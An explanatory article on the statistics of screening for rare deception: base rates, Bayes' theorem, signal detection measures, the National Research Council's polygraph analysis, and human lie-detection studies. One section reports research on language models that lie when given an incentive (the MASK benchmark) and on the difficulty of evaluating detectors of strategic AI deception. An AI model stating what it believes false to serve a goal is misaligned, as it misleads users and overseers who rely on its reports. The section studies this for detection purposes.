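# Screening for rare deception: signal detection, base rates and false positives

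## What a lie detector's score can and cannot tell you

A lie detector is any procedure that classifies statements, or the people and machines that make them, as probably deceptive or probably honest. Examples include reading a polygraph chart of someone's breathing and sweating, judging an interviewee on a hunch, and using software to search the inner workings of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) for signs of deceit. A lie is a statement its maker believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Screening means running the detector on a whole population, such as every job applicant or every message, when most of that population is usually honest. The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on how rare lies are, as well as on how good the detector is.

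The table shows how a detector that correctly identifies 90% of lies and 90% of truths would perform on two sets of 1,000 statements, one with 500 lies and one with ten.

| | 500 lies in 1,000 | 10 lies in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Lies missed | 50 | 1 |
| Truths flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Truths passed | 450 | 891 |
| Correct flags | 450 of 500 (90%) | 9 of 108 (about 8%) |

In both columns, the detector catches nine lies in ten and clears nine truths in ten. But the second column has 990 truths and only ten lies. The detector therefore flags 99 truths and nine lies, which is eleven false flags for every correct one.

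### The names of the rates

Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector flags, which is 90% in the example. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate, and psychologists call it the hit rate. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that the detector flags, here 10%. Doctors tend to quote specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all screened statements that are lies, which is 50% in one column and 1% in the other.

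The positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged statements that are lies. It is the 90% and the 8% in the bottom row. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged statements that are honest. With ten lies, it is 891 of 892, or 99.9%, which is only 0.9 percentage points higher than the share of all statements that are honest.

A researcher can measure sensitivity and the false positive rate on any mix of lies and truths, say fifty of each, and apply both figures to a population with a different mix. This works only if the population's lies and truths resemble those in the test, which is far from certain. Even if they do, the predictive values don't carry over, because they depend on the base rate.

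### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The quickest way to do this arithmetic is with odds, meaning the number of lies for each truth. Ten lies and 990 truths give odds of 1 to 99. Now throw away everything the detector did not flag. A share of the lies survives, equal to the sensitivity, and a share of the truths survives, equal to the false positive rate. So the odds change by the ratio of those two shares:

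odds of a lie after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

This is Bayes' theorem, the general rule for revising a probability given new evidence. For the example detector, the ratio is 90% ÷ 10% = 9. With 500 lies in 1,000, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. With ten lies, they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, or 1:11, which is a probability of one in twelve, the same 8% as before. With one lie, they rise only to 9:999, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The National Research Council's much-quoted table of ten spies among 10,000 employees uses the same calculation.

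The formula also shows that when lies are rare, nearly all the possible improvement in positive predictive value comes from lowering the false positive rate. If an engineer raises the sensitivity from 90% to 100% and leaves the false positive rate alone, the ratio goes from 9 to 10. With ten lies in 1,000, the positive predictive value then rises only from 8% to 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the ratio has to reach 99, which at 90% sensitivity requires a false positive rate of about 0.9%. With one lie in 1,000, the false positive rate has to be about 0.09%. If the false positive rate is well above the base rate, most flags will be wrong, even for a detector that never misses a lie.

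People often commit the base-rate fallacy, which means judging a case by the evidence specific to it and ignoring how common such cases are. In screening, someone hears "the detector flags 90% of lies" and takes it to mean "90% of flagged statements are lies". David Eddy, writing about reasoning in clinical medicine in 1982, asked an informal sample of physicians about a cancer with a 1% prior probability and a test that detects 80% of cancers with a 10% false positive rate. About 95 in 100 of the physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive test at around 75%, but the right answer is about 7.5%. Experience can make the mistake worse, because someone who learned to use a detector in a laboratory where half the statements were lies has seen nine in ten flags turn out to be right.

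The relevant base rate is the one for the group that takes the test. Suppose money has gone missing, only five people had a key, one of them took it, and all five deny it. The odds that a given denial is a lie start at 1 to 4. A flag from the same mediocre detector raises them to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. A detector that is close to useless for screening a whole workforce can be quite informative about a short list of suspects, because other evidence has already raised the odds.

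### Why "accuracy" says so little

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The example detector is 90% accurate in both columns of the table, so accuracy doesn't show what changed between them. Accuracy can also rank a worse detector higher. When one statement in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that never flags anything catches no lies but is 99.9% accurate, compared with 90% for the example detector.

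When lies and truths are equally common, the percentage of correct answers is less misleading, but it still mixes a judge's ability to tell them apart with the judge's readiness to answer "lie". *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), an encyclopedia article, illustrates this with two imaginary people who are tested on whether they have seen certain faces before. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is 84% correct and the second 74%. On the standard model, their memories are equally good, and the second is just much readier to answer "old". Similarly, a judge who is very ready to answer "lie" can score lower than another who is no better at telling lies from truths.

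### Scores, thresholds and signal detection theory

A lie detector first produces a score, such as a number from a polygraph chart or an interviewer's private sense that something is off. Lies score higher than truths on average, but some nervous truth-tellers score high and some relaxed liars score low, so the two distributions overlap. The detector then flags every score above a threshold as a lie.

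Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more true statements, and raising it does the reverse. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to catch more lies while flagging fewer true statements is to reduce the overlap between the distributions of scores for the two, which requires a better detector or lies that are easier to detect.

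Signal detection theory came out of radar. *Psychophysical Methods And Signal Detection* traces it to the early 1950s, when Peterson, Birdsall and Fox applied statistical decision theory to picking a real signal out of noise. Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green, at the University of Michigan, turned it into a theory of human perception, and Swets later helped apply it to medical diagnosis. Stanislaw and Todorov list lie detection among its applications, with lies as the signal and truths as the noise.

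The simplest version of the theory assumes that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is then the distance between the average lie and the average truth, in standard deviations. Nobody needs to see the scores to work it out. The sensitivity and the false positive rate are enough:

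d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(90%) is 1.28. The formula works because the false positive rate determines how far the threshold is above the average score for truths, the sensitivity determines how far it is below the average score for lies, and these two distances add up to the gap between the averages.

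Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with a sensitivity of 93.32% and a false positive rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2. A d′ of 0 means the detector cannot tell lies from truths at all. For the 90% detector d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. (One trap for readers of this literature is that psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", the word that medicine uses for the hit rate.)

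Response bias is the readiness to say "lie", whatever the power to tell lies from truths. The usual measure is

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]

which is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the two averages. Zero means no bias. A negative c means a lean towards "lie" and a positive c a lean towards "truth", though some authors drop the minus sign and so reverse this. In Stanislaw and Todorov's case c is −0.5. Wixted's two people both have a d′ of about 2, but the cautious one has a c of 0 and the other a c of about −1.

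If the scores do follow equal-width bell curves, we can calculate how the 90% detector would perform at a stricter threshold. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 statements, ten of them lies, with d′ still at 2.56.

| c | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| 1.04 | 59% | 1% | about 6 of 16 (37%) |
| 1.81 | 30% | 0.1% | about 3 of 4 (75%) |

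So a user can get trustworthy flags from an ordinary detector by accepting that it will miss most lies. The lower rows are somewhat doubtful, though, because they depend on the far tail of the bell curve, where a few truth-tellers with very high scores would make the figures wrong. Checking a false positive rate of 0.1% also requires thousands of statements known to be honest. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and it can't be tested with a single pair of rates.

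### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from early radar work) plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve follows the diagonal if the detector is useless and bows towards the top left corner if it is good. Discriminability determines which curve a detector is on, and response bias determines where on that curve it operates.

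The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. Landy proves this in a handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, by dividing the area into strips. The lies at each score contribute a thin strip, as tall as their share of all lies and as wide as the share of truths that score lower. The sum of the strips is both the area and the chance that a random lie outscores a random truth. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the AUROC equals the share of a standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2, which is 0.92 for Stanislaw and Todorov's case and about 0.965 for the 90% detector.

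The detector whose flags are wrong eleven times in twelve when 1% of statements are lies has an AUROC of 0.965, which would look excellent in most papers. The ROC curve doesn't depend on the proportion of statements that are lies, whereas precision-recall curves do, because they plot the positive predictive value. AUROC is a fair way to compare two detectors in general, but it doesn't measure how likely a particular flag is to be correct.

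The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Landy derives the rule that a detector should report a signal only when the evidence favours one by more than the odds against a signal, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. With ten lies in 1,000 and equally harmful mistakes, a score should trigger a flag only if it is at least 99 times as likely to come from a lie as from a truth. For the 90% detector, that puts c at about 1.79, almost exactly the value in the strictest row of the table. If missing a lie is 99 times as bad as accusing an honest person, the two factors cancel and the threshold should return to the middle, despite the false flags it produces there. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, for whom bombs are very rare and missing one is a disaster.

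Landy reports that human judges typically move their threshold in the right direction when signals become rare or common, but not far enough. Laboratory experiments usually avoid this issue by presenting signals and non-signals in equal numbers.

### Lying and being wrong

These calculations require independent knowledge of which test statements were lies, called the ground truth. It is easy to label false statements as lies by mistake, because checking whether a statement is false is usually much easier than checking whether the speaker believed it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are false, but only ten of those are lies and the other 40 are honest mistakes. A perfect fact-checker would flag all 50, so if it were used as a lie detector, four in five of its flags would be wrong. It would also miss a liar who is misinformed and says something true by accident.

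Language models make many honest mistakes, so writers on AI have had to distinguish explicitly between lying and being wrong. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it only makes statements that it believes, and truthful if it only, or almost only, makes statements that are true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around this difference in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say otherwise, such as writing a press statement, and counted a lie when the statement contradicted the belief. They measured the accuracy of the belief separately. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 87%) but score lower on honesty (−60%), so a test of factual accuracy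 would have ranked the models in roughly the wrong order for honesty.

Deception is yet another category. The instructions for an AI deception monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warn that individually true statements can deceive if someone selects or frames them to create a false impression. A detector of lies, narrowly defined, has no reason to react to those statements. Conversely, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and sets aside models that say what they know to be false without any such intent. A detector that responds to one of these categories may not detect another, so a published figure means little unless readers know which category the researchers labelled.

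A model's beliefs are also hard to establish. For some AI systems, researchers have no insight into what, if anything, the system takes to be true, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty in those cases as "operationally undefined". Smith and colleagues show that a prompt meant to induce a lie can sometimes change what the model believes, which makes the supposed lie honest. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim new evidence. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated pipeline agreed with them 86.4% of the time. Disagreement on that scale makes it hard to verify a false positive rate of 1%, because a handful of mislabelled statements can double the measured rate or reduce it to zero. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples of strategic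 deception needed to test a detector properly.

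## The National Research Council's calculation of ten spies among 10,000 employees

In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening employees by polygraph after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. Many laboratory scientists objected that the method was unscientific. At the request of Congress, the department commissioned a review, which the National Research Council published as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The statistician Stephen Fienberg chaired the review committee, which included John Swets, a psychologist who helped develop signal detection theory.

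The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph test with an accuracy index (A) of 0.90. The accuracy index is the polygraph literature's name for the AUROC, so a randomly chosen spy outscores a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. The committee expected polygraph tests in the field to be less accurate than this. It calculated the results for two thresholds, a low one it called "suspicious" and a high one it called "friendly".

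| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Friendly threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the suspicious threshold, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. At the friendly threshold, 41 people fail and two of them are spies, so a failed test is much stronger evidence of spying, but eight of the ten spies pass.

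People who fail the same test are more likely to be guilty in a criminal investigation, where a larger share of those tested are guilty. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by the committee's chair and two colleagues, describes 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty. At the suspicious threshold, about 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent suspects fail, so five in six of those who fail are guilty. At the friendly threshold, about 1,000 guilty and 19 innocent suspects fail, so 98% of those who fail are guilty. According to the article, even a five-in-six chance of guilt would leave reasonable doubt.

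### Rebuilding the table

The committee used the simplest version of signal detection theory, with two equally wide bell curves, which its report calls the equivariance binormal model. Anyone with a table of the normal distribution can repeat the calculation.

Start with the distance between the curves. The difference between a random spy's score and a random loyal employee's averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the variances add. That is why A is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of d′/√2, and turning this round gives

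d′ = √2 × z(0.90) = 1.414 × 1.282 ≈ 1.81

To catch 80% of spies, the threshold has to be z(80%), or 0.84 standard deviations, below the spies' average score. The spies' average is 1.81 standard deviations above the loyal employees' average, so the threshold is 1.81 − 0.84 = 0.97 standard deviations above the loyal average. About 16.6% of a bell curve lies above that point, so about 1,660 of the 9,990 loyal employees fail.

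The friendly threshold, which catches 20% of spies, is 0.84 standard deviations above the spies' average score and 2.65 above the loyal employees' average. About 40 loyal employees, or 0.4%, score above it.

The friendly figure matches the printed 39, but the suspicious figure is about 60 higher than the printed 1,598. A note elsewhere in the report gives 1,664 for the same case. Rounding could explain the gap, since an A of 0.903 instead of 0.900 produces 1,598. The National Research Council also warns that its numerical results "should not be taken literally". It chose the model for convenience and expected any other believable pair of curves to give results of the same order of magnitude.

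That expectation is more reliable for the 1,598 than for the 39. Suppose that 1% of loyal employees are so anxious about the test that they score above any threshold. At the suspicious threshold, the number of loyal employees who fail rises only from about 1,600 to about 1,680. At the friendly threshold, it rises from 39 to nearly 140, and the share of flagged employees who are spies falls from one in 20 to one in 70.

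### The false positive index

The committee summed up the trade-off in one number, the false positive index, which is the number of honest people flagged for each liar correctly flagged. To derive it, take N people with a base rate p, and a test with sensitivity s and false positive rate f. The test flags N × (1 − p) × f honest people and N × p × s liars. N cancels when we divide one by the other:

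false positive index = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [f ÷ s]

The index is the odds form of Bayes' theorem with the ratio inverted, so the positive predictive value is 1 ÷ (1 + index). At the suspicious threshold, the index is 999 × 0.16 ÷ 0.80, or about 200.

An appendix by the National Research Council gives the index for a range of tests. These are its values when the threshold catches half of the liars:

| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
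|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 | 545 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 23 | 41 | 54 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The index rises about eightfold across a row, from a good test to a poor one, and about 1,000-fold up a column. The threshold also has a moderate effect. With A at 0.90 and one spy in 1,000, the index is 208 if the test catches 80% of spies, 70 if it catches half and 20 if it catches a fifth.

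The formula explains the difference, because accuracy and threshold affect the index only through f ÷ s. If a test is no better than guessing, f equals s, the ratio is 1, and the index equals the odds against lying, which are 999 to 1 in the spy example. A better test lowers the ratio towards zero. Across the appendix's tables, f ÷ s falls by a factor of 37, from 0.74 for the least accurate test at the threshold that flags the most people to 0.02 for the most accurate test at the threshold that flags the fewest. In the same tables, the odds against lying range from 1 to 1 up to 999 to 1, and in practice they can be much higher.

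A failed test means different things depending on how common guilt is among the people tested. Suppose a test with A = 0.80 uses a threshold that catches half the liars and has a false positive rate of 11.7%. Someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty if half the suspects are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance of being a spy in a workforce with one spy in 1,000. Because of this contrast, the National Research Council insisted that nobody should infer from a polygraph's success in criminal cases that it is fit for screening.

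The claim that "base rate matters most" applies to tests of the quality the committee had in front of it. The formula doesn't rule out an f ÷ s of one in a million, and a test that good would make rare spies easy to find. But even for half of the flags to be correct with one spy in 1,000, at 80% sensitivity, A would have to be about 0.998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), the American Polygraph Association cites studies with accuracies from 80% to 98%. Even if we accept 98%, and take it to mean that the test catches 98% of spies and clears 98% of loyal employees, about 20 loyal employees fail for each spy.

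The assumed base rate of one in 1,000 may also be too high. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. At that base rate, with A = 0.90 and the suspicious threshold, the index is about 20,000. If nine other spies went uncaught, the index is still about 2,000.

### How many spies a friendly test catches

Different federal agencies seemed to set different thresholds. In several of their screening programmes, including the Energy Department's, so few employees failed that the committee inferred a friendly threshold (the agencies' own counts belong to the records of screening programmes). When spies are very rare, nearly everyone who fails is loyal, so the share of employees who fail is almost the same as the false positive rate. That fixes the threshold, and anyone prepared to assume a value of A can then work out the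 sensitivity, even for a programme that has never caught a spy. The committee's results were:

| Share of employees who fail | Spies caught if A = 0.90 | If A = 0.80 | If A = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48% | 25% | 14% |
| 1% | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The committee applied this to Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years and whose case led the bureau to test about 700 of its staff. It judged that if Hanssen had taken tests of this kind three times in 15 years, he would probably have done considerable damage before he failed one. In the table, with 1% failing and A = 0.80, he would have a 13% chance of failing each test. If the three results were independent, he would pass all of them about two times in three. His chances would be better if he stayed calm when lying. Even if he had failed, the result would not have distinguished him from the many loyal colleagues who also failed.

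### What a pass proves

The arithmetic for people who pass is similar. The odds of lying change by the ratio of the share of liars who pass to the share of honest people who pass:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)

At the suspicious threshold, 20% of spies and 84% of non-spies pass, a ratio of 0.24. Passing therefore lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200 (two spies among 8,394 people who pass). At the friendly threshold, 80% of spies and 99.6% of non-spies pass, a ratio of 0.80, so passing lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,250.

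A fourfold reduction in the chance that someone who passes is a spy is useful information, but that chance was already small, and the reduction requires putting 1,598 loyal employees under suspicion. Passing the friendly version provides almost no reassurance. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that someone who passes is "cleared". The committee considered this belief a danger in itself, because an agency that trusts passing results may relax the precautions that would otherwise catch a spy. It criticised two recent commissions on security, one on the FBI and one on the Energy Department's laboratories, for trying to limit the harm from false positives without saying openly that spies would pass.

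The FBI commission, led by former FBI director William Webster, had proposed testing only staff who might pose the greatest risk, and claimed that this would minimize false positives. The committee replied that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives, but does not change each honest person's risk of failing or the chance that a given flag is wrong. The second point depends on how the bureau chooses whom to test. If it selects people because they handle the most damaging secrets, spies may be no more common among them than among other staff, and the committee's point holds. If it selects people because their finances or contacts look suspicious, the base rate rises and a larger share of the flags are correct.

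The committee concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it when they screen employees for security risks. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies' news release on the findings, quotes Fienberg calling the polygraph "a blunt instrument". The committee based its conclusion on the base rate and on the polygraph's accuracy, which is almost certainly lower in screening, where examiners have to ask general questions, than in the investigation of a known event.

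The committee extended its reasoning to any technique of similar accuracy, and later writers have applied it to other machines. For instance, *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) cites the Council's argument about rare events in discussing iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for travellers at European borders.

### Meehl and Rosen, and the best threshold

Meehl and Rosen made this argument to clinical psychologists long before the report, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). Clinicians were using test scores to help diagnose people and choose their treatment. "Antecedent probability" is Meehl and Rosen's term for the base rate. They held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone.

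By this standard, both of the committee's thresholds fail. Declaring all 10,000 employees loyal without testing anyone gives 9,990 correct decisions, compared with 9,953 at the friendly threshold and 8,400 at the suspicious one.

But counting correct decisions treats a missed spy and a wrongly suspected employee as equally bad, which few security officers would accept. We can drop that assumption. Suppose an employee has a particular score, and let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely that score is from a spy than from a loyal employee. Passing the employee does harm only if the employee is a spy, so its expected cost is the probability of that times the cost of a miss. Flagging does harm only if the employee is loyal, so its expected cost is the probability of that times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

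odds that the employee is a spy, given the score > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

By Bayes' theorem, the odds given the score are the odds beforehand times L. Moving the prior odds to the other side gives Landy's rule for the best threshold:

flag when L > (odds against lying) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The cost of a miss is how much worse it is to pass a spy than to flag one, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a loyal employee than to pass one.

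If missing a spy and flagging an innocent employee are equally bad, and one employee in 1,000 is a spy, L has to exceed 999 to justify flagging someone. Few scores reach this level in the model with A = 0.90, so a test held to Meehl and Rosen's standard would catch fewer than one spy in 500, which is practically the same as not testing.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's choice of threshold how bad they must think a missed spy is compared with a false alarm. At the suspicious threshold, a spy is only about 1.12 times as likely as a loyal employee to get the borderline score. That threshold is best if a missed spy is about 890 times as bad as a false alarm (999 ÷ 1.12). At the friendly threshold, a spy is about 24 times as likely to get the borderline score, which implies that a missed spy is about 42 times as bad.

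The false positive index can also help decide whether to run the test at all. At the suspicious threshold, the agency catches eight spies but raises 1,598 false alarms. Leaving aside the cost of the tests and any effect on behaviour, this is better than not testing only if a missed spy is at least 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the same figure as the index. At the friendly threshold, the break-even figure is about 20. Someone who thinks a single spy can do more harm than 1,000 unjust suspicions can therefore accept every number in the committee's table and still want the test.

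The committee knew this and left the choice to elected officials. In an appendix on decision analysis, the National Research Council described how one might set a threshold from Bayes' theorem and the net harm of each kind of error, and explained why it had not done so. The harm from an undetected spy is the hardest to estimate because it varies so much. Prosecutors charged 139 Americans with spying between 1940 and 1994, and many were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets. A successful spy, however, can betray agents' identities or whole technologies. The harm from false alarms also varies. Turning away a job applicant usually does the government little harm, whereas leaving an experienced weapons scientist's status unresolved wastes years of training and may itself damage security. So a threshold that flags more people is easier to defend for recruits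 than for existing staff, even if spies are equally rare in both groups.

### Lesser offences

Supporters of screening have several replies, and the committee accepted parts of most of them. The simplest is that screening also looks for offences less serious than espionage, such as unauthorized disclosure of secrets, which the National Research Council thought far more common (its example was "pillow talk"). If one employee in ten has committed such an offence, the suspicious threshold with A = 0.90 gives an index of 1.9, and about a third of those who fail are hiding an offence. With A = 0.80, about a fifth are. These results are useful to a security officer who has time to follow them up.

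The committee made a similar allowance for what it called focused screening, such as sorting hundreds of detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizable share of whom might have belonged to Al Qaeda. The base rate is higher in such cases, and examiners can ask about details that only members would know, such as the layout of a training camp.

Among employees, however, detecting minor offences doesn't help to find spies and may make them harder to find. A loyal scientist who once told a spouse too much and reacts to the question is a correct flag for indiscretion but a false positive for espionage, and his chart looks the same as a spy's. The questions are also vague. The National Research Council gives the example "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" and points out that examinees may believe they are lying when their answer is true. If an employee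 wrongly thinks that a harmless conversation broke the rules and answers no, he is lying even though his answer is true. A perfect lie detector would flag him, but the agency would learn nothing about its security.

### Deterrence and admissions

The most serious defence of the polygraph is that it can be useful without detecting lies. If employees believe the test works, some will not become spies, some risky applicants will never apply, and some offenders will confess during the examination. A table of passes and fails doesn't show these effects. Issues in Science and Technology distinguishes validity (the results show who is lying) from utility (the procedure changes what people do), and criticises the use of success in obtaining confessions as proof of validity.

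On the basis of field reports and indirect evidence, the committee believed that the polygraph probably has some deterrent value, but it was struck by how little research there was on deterrence. The National Research Council's appendix on decision analysis treats deterrence as a reduction in the probability that an employee is a spy. Successful deterrence therefore makes a failed test weaker evidence of spying. Suppose the prospect of the test halves the number of spies in the example from ten to five. Deterrence has then prevented five betrayals without flagging anyone, which could easily be the programme's greatest benefit. But the suspicious threshold catches four of the remaining five spies and still fails about 1,600 loyal employees, so the false positive index doubles to 400 loyal employees failed for each spy caught.

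Confessions avoid the base-rate problem, because a confession with details that investigators can check is strong evidence whatever the polygraph chart shows. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Office of Technology Assessment found in 1983 that officials deciding on clearances at the National Security Agency were more interested in what people admitted during the examination than in the test result. But a programme that depends on confessions will mostly catch people who believe the machine works and lose their nerve. The committee thought such a programme quite unlikely to uncover a spy who is neither deterred nor willing to confess. A foreign intelligence service would presumably tell its agents about the machine's limits.

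Both benefits come from what people believe about the polygraph, so in principle a convincing fake machine would work as well. The National Research Council observed that belief in a highly accurate polygraph probably makes it a better deterrent, but also leads officials to trust passes that they shouldn't. Ideally, employees would overrate the machine and security officers would not, but the two groups share workplaces and news sources. If deterrence is the purpose, an agency also has little reason to punish anyone for a failed test, since the result adds almost nothing to the case against them.

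### Flags that only start an inquiry

In 2003 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, proposed to keep the screening programme. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said the department used the polygraph only alongside other information, and treated a failed test as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. He considered this compatible with the committee's findings. It partly was, because the committee had advised that if agencies screen at all, they should use a failed test only to start a detailed follow-up.

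If a failed test leads only to a discreet check of bank records, a false alarm does much less harm than if it ends a career, so a lower threshold becomes reasonable. A failed test also raises the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, so investigators who look only at people who failed have a fifth as many files to read per spy.

A failed polygraph is supposed to trigger an investigation, so its usefulness depends on what the investigation can establish. The National Research Council compared the polygraph with medical screening, where doctors sometimes use an imperfect test for a rare disease if it is far more accurate than the polygraph, or if a better test is available for patients who test positive. No such follow-up test exists for the polygraph, and a second test would add less if it erred about the same people. An investigation that finds nothing can't prove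 that an employee is loyal, so the suspicion may remain. The CIA at one time had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the Webster commission described officers who had failed only the polygraph and were in practice suspended, sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale".

Senators from both parties criticised Abraham's proposal, and in October 2006 the department ended polygraph screening without specific cause. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of employees due for testing under the new rule at 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–2007, compared with more than 20,000 under the earlier plan. One of the new grounds for a test is evidence that an employee may have hidden dealings with a foreign power. The base rate of spying is higher among employees tested for that reason, much as the base rate of guilt is higher among suspects in a criminal investigation. Another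 ground is random selection, which the department defended as a deterrent, citing the committee's view that testing at predictable intervals probably deters less. Among employees picked at random, the base rate is no higher than before, so a failed test is still weak evidence of spying.

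## Experiments with human judges: discrimination and response bias

The National Research Council had to assume a value of A for its hypothetical spies. Psychologists have measured how well ordinary people detect lies by watching and listening to a stranger. They found an A of about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one kind of experiment, which *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes. The researcher asks volunteers, usually college students, to make some true statements and some false ones, for instance about their attitudes or events they have witnessed. Other volunteers watch films of these statements and judge whether each one is a lie or the truth. Because the researcher decides who lies, the ground truth is about as reliable as any in this field. Usually half the statements are lies, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the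 time.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, the earliest from 1941. In these, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 people. It left out studies in which the judges had special training, knew the speaker or could consult an aid such as a polygraph chart. In the typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 people, who spoke for just under a minute apiece. Of the 384 separate groups of judges, 343 assessed equal numbers of lies and truths.

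On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47.6% of the lies and 61.3% of the truths, so their false positive rate was 38.7%. The usual formula gives

d′ = z(47.6%) − z(38.7%) = −0.06 + 0.29 = 0.23

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group and got an average of 0.24, compared with 1.81 for the imaginary polygraph in the spy example. With a d′ of 0.24, the bell curves for lies and truths overlap by about 90%. The response bias c is about 0.17, a modest lean towards answering "truth".

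Accuracy varied little from study to study. It was between 50% and 58% in the middle half of the groups, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional score of about 70% to chance in small tests. The share of statements that judges called true varied more. After allowing for sampling error, its standard deviation between studies was 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for accuracy. Where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to believe fewer of the true statements (a correlation of −0.53).

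Bond and DePaulo also report a d of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This d, written without the prime, is easy to confuse with d′. Both divide a gap between lies and truths by a standard deviation, but for d the standard deviation is mostly the spread between judges, each averaged over several statements. A d of 0.40 indicates how easy it is to show that judges as a group beat chance, but it is a poor guide to how far anyone should trust one judge's verdict on one statement. Human lie detection can therefore be "both poor in an absolute sense and, statistically, substantially better than chance", as *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* puts it.

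### The same judges with fewer lies

The table applies Bond and DePaulo's two rates, 47.6% of lies and 38.7% of truths called lies, to other mixes of statements.

| Share of statements that are lies | Judges' accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "truth" | "Lie" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 25% | 79% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 25% | 58% | 75% | 29% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
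| 1% | 61% | 99% | 1.2% |

As lies become rarer, the judges' overall accuracy rises, but their accusations become much less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, the judges label 48 of the lies and 348 of the 900 truths as lies. A "lie" verdict raises the probability that a statement is a lie from 10% to 12%, and a "truth" verdict lowers it to just under 9%. Always answering "truth" would be correct 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the judges.

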